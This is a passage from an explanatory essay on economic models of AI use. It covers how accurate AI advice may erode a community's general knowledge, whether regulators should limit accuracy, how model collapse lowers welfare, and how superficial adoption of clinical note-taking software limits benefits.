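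This hump-shaped curve describes accuracy, not adoption, because everyone in the model receives the AI's advice on every decision (adoption is always 1). The curve therefore gives no reason to think that people should consult an accurate AI only some of the time.

### When general knowledge disappears

In the example above, general knowledge shrinks but never disappears. Acemoglu and colleagues find that it can disappear if effort responds strongly enough to its reward. The elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. If the elasticity is above 4, a community with little general knowledge loses all of it.

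The figure of 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain general knowledge with the effort people choose when X is close to zero. By the equation for general knowledge, the community loses about Σ²X² per generation, so it needs effort proportional to X² to replace the loss. But the reward for effort is proportional to √X, so people choose effort proportional to X^(1/(2(α − 1))). This exponent is greater than 2 when the elasticity is greater than 4. Effort then shrinks faster than the amount needed as X falls, so knowledge keeps falling.

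With an elasticity above 4, a community can still keep a high level of knowledge if it starts with enough and the AI is not too accurate. The more accurate the AI, the more knowledge the community needs to start with. Above a certain accuracy, which Acemoglu and colleagues call the complete-collapse threshold, no starting amount is enough. Long-run knowledge drops abruptly to zero when accuracy passes this threshold, rather than declining smoothly to zero as accuracy approaches it.

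The accuracy that maximises welfare is always below the threshold. In very large communities, it approaches the threshold divided by α, which is about 83% of the threshold if α is 1.2.

### Should regulators limit accuracy?

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator that deliberately adds random noise to an AI's advice. In their example, the AI has a precision of 4 (an error variance of 0.25), and adding noise with a variance of about 0.58 would reduce its precision to 1.2, the level that maximises long-run welfare. If a community is already at risk of collapse, the regulator would first suspend AI advice until general knowledge recovers, then permanently limit its precision. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, calls the best level of accuracy a "sweet spot" in its summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026).

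Under the policy, people today would get worse advice for the sake of later generations. In the example, if the regulator limited the AI's precision to 1.2 instead of allowing 8, the first generation to use it would get 72% of decisions right instead of 83%. If those decisions were medical, the limit would harm patients whom better advice could have helped.

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) doubt that governments could enforce such a limit. No company wants to make its product worse, accuracy is hard to define in law, and countries competing over AI would have little reason to cooperate. Kallel and El Louadi prefer the model's other remedy, helping people share what they learn. In the model, better sharing always raises welfare because it makes each person's effort more useful to others, and the extra general knowledge encourages people to learn.

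### Who else could keep knowledge alive?

In the model, knowledge declines because everyone learns for the same private reason, and AI weakens that reason for everyone at once. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities include older experts whose main work is preserving knowledge and passing it on. Accurate advice about individual cases wouldn't stop them from doing that work. Kallel and El Louadi add that curiosity, professional standards and legal liability keep many people learning even when they could rely on a machine.

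AI may also produce general knowledge itself. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. AI models now prove new theorems in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues exclude this possibility from their main model but add it in an extension. There, a steady supply of knowledge from AI prevents complete collapse, but more accurate advice still reduces what people learn and how much the community knows.

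Even a modest supply of this kind can change the conclusion about welfare. In the example, people without AI add about 1.7 units of precision to general knowledge in each generation. Suppose they all use an AI with a precision of 8, but older experts, enthusiasts or the AI itself reliably add 0.125 units per generation. By the paper's equations, people would be about as well off as with no AI. If those sources added 1 unit instead, people would get about 79% of decisions right, compared with 60% without AI. So in this example, very accurate AI does lasting harm only if other sources add less than about 7% of what people used to contribute. Different assumptions would change that percentage, but the example suggests that the case for limiting accuracy is fragile.

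None of these sources is guaranteed. Today's older experts learned when they were young, so if AI discourages novices from learning, there will eventually be fewer experts to replace them. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI discovery because computers can check whether a proof is correct. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that where checking is slow or expensive, AI systems may mostly repeat what is already in their data.

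AI could also help people pool what they know, for example by turning an engineer's private fix into a clear public guide. In another extension, Acemoglu and colleagues assume this ability grows with the accuracy of the AI's advice. In that case, general knowledge still vanishes as accuracy keeps rising, unless pooling improves fast enough to make up for the lost effort.

The elasticity of effort is the most important unknown, and nobody has measured it. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times and recording how much each team contributes to public knowledge. The closest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, cited by Kallel and El Louadi, found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable platforms, in the six months after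 ChatGPT's release. But programmers may have moved their discussions to private chats and company wikis, so the site could be losing knowledge that still exists elsewhere.

Kallel and El Louadi also propose checking whether AI recommendations get worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. This would be useful to know, but it wouldn't test the original equations, in which the AI's precision stays constant while people lose the general knowledge they need to use its advice.

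### When using AI makes later AI worse

The AI itself could get worse if developers train new models on text that earlier models wrote. Repeated training of this kind can make a model's output less varied and less accurate, a problem researchers call "model collapse".

In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) study people who work in pairs and share the benefits, like two colleagues writing a report. Each can do their share themselves, leave it to AI or do nothing. In one of the paper's cases, a person who does the work without AI loses 2 points, and each member of the pair gains 2.25. A person who uses AI loses only 1.5 points. Each member still gains 2.25 when almost nobody uses AI, but gains less as more people use it.

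Let x be the share of people who use AI, c the saving in effort and m the strength of model collapse. If everyone else does the work personally, AI changes the average payoff by

cx − mx²

In this case c = 0.5 and m = 2.

| Share using AI | Change in average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 12.5% | +0.03 |
| 25% | 0 |
| 50% | −0.25 |

This hump-shaped curve does describe adoption. Welfare is highest when an eighth of people use AI, but use keeps spreading until half of them do. At that point, an AI user saves 0.5 in effort and loses 0.5 from the lower quality of the work, so nobody gains by switching. But the user's partner also loses 0.5, and everyone's use makes the AI worse for other users. The average payoff is 2.25, compared with 2.5 if AI had never existed.

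Baumann and colleagues prove that AI lowers welfare whenever people would have done the work without it and the population settles into a stable mix of human and AI work. The result doesn't depend on AI quality falling in a straight line. For tasks nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing routine meetings, AI raises welfare even if its quality falls. But habits formed on such tasks can spread to work where AI does harm.

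The model assumes that AI work is never better than human work and that developers can't prevent the decline, but they can filter their training data or keep offering an older model that works better. AI-generated text has spread widely while models have continued to improve, so any such effect has not yet outweighed other progress. Baumann and colleagues also expect model collapse to be weaker for some kinds of advice, such as medical diagnosis, where AI supports a doctor's decision and produces little public text. This could change as more AI-written notes enter patients' records.

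### When everyone uses the tool but little changes

Wide use of AI can also bring too little benefit when people use it only superficially. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) gives the example of software that listens to medical consultations and writes the notes. A doctor can use it just to save time on paperwork. The benefit is larger if the clinic also changes its appointments and staffing so that doctors can see more patients, but that works only if enough doctors reorganise their work.

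Suppose a doctor who uses the software only for notes gains 2 hours a week. A doctor who also reorganises loses 2 hours a week until the rest of the clinic adapts, then gains 4. Ercole defines effective adoption as the share of doctors who have reorganised plus a fraction of the share who use the software only for notes. If that fraction is 0.2 and the clinic adapts once effective adoption reaches 0.6, at least half of the doctors must reorganise (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6). Below that point, doctors do better using the software only for notes, and those who have reorganised tend to give up.

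In this model, the loss comes from how people use the AI rather than how often they consult it. A survey would find 100% adoption whether every doctor had reorganised or none had.

Doctors may also doubt that they will share in the benefits. In the example, reorganising the whole clinic is worth an extra 6 hours to each doctor. If doctors expect management to take half of that by adding work, they expect to gain only 1 hour at first, less than they get by using the software only for notes. Ercole therefore recommends setting each side's share by contract before introducing the software, then starting with whole teams instead of scattered individuals. A failed attempt may make the next one easier if the clinic adapts for long enough, but it can also leave doctors less willing to trust management.

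Ercole has not fitted the model to data, so it is a possible explanation for disappointing results but does not show how common the trap is. Hospitals could look for the trap by recording changes in appointments and staffing as well as the number of doctors who use the software.
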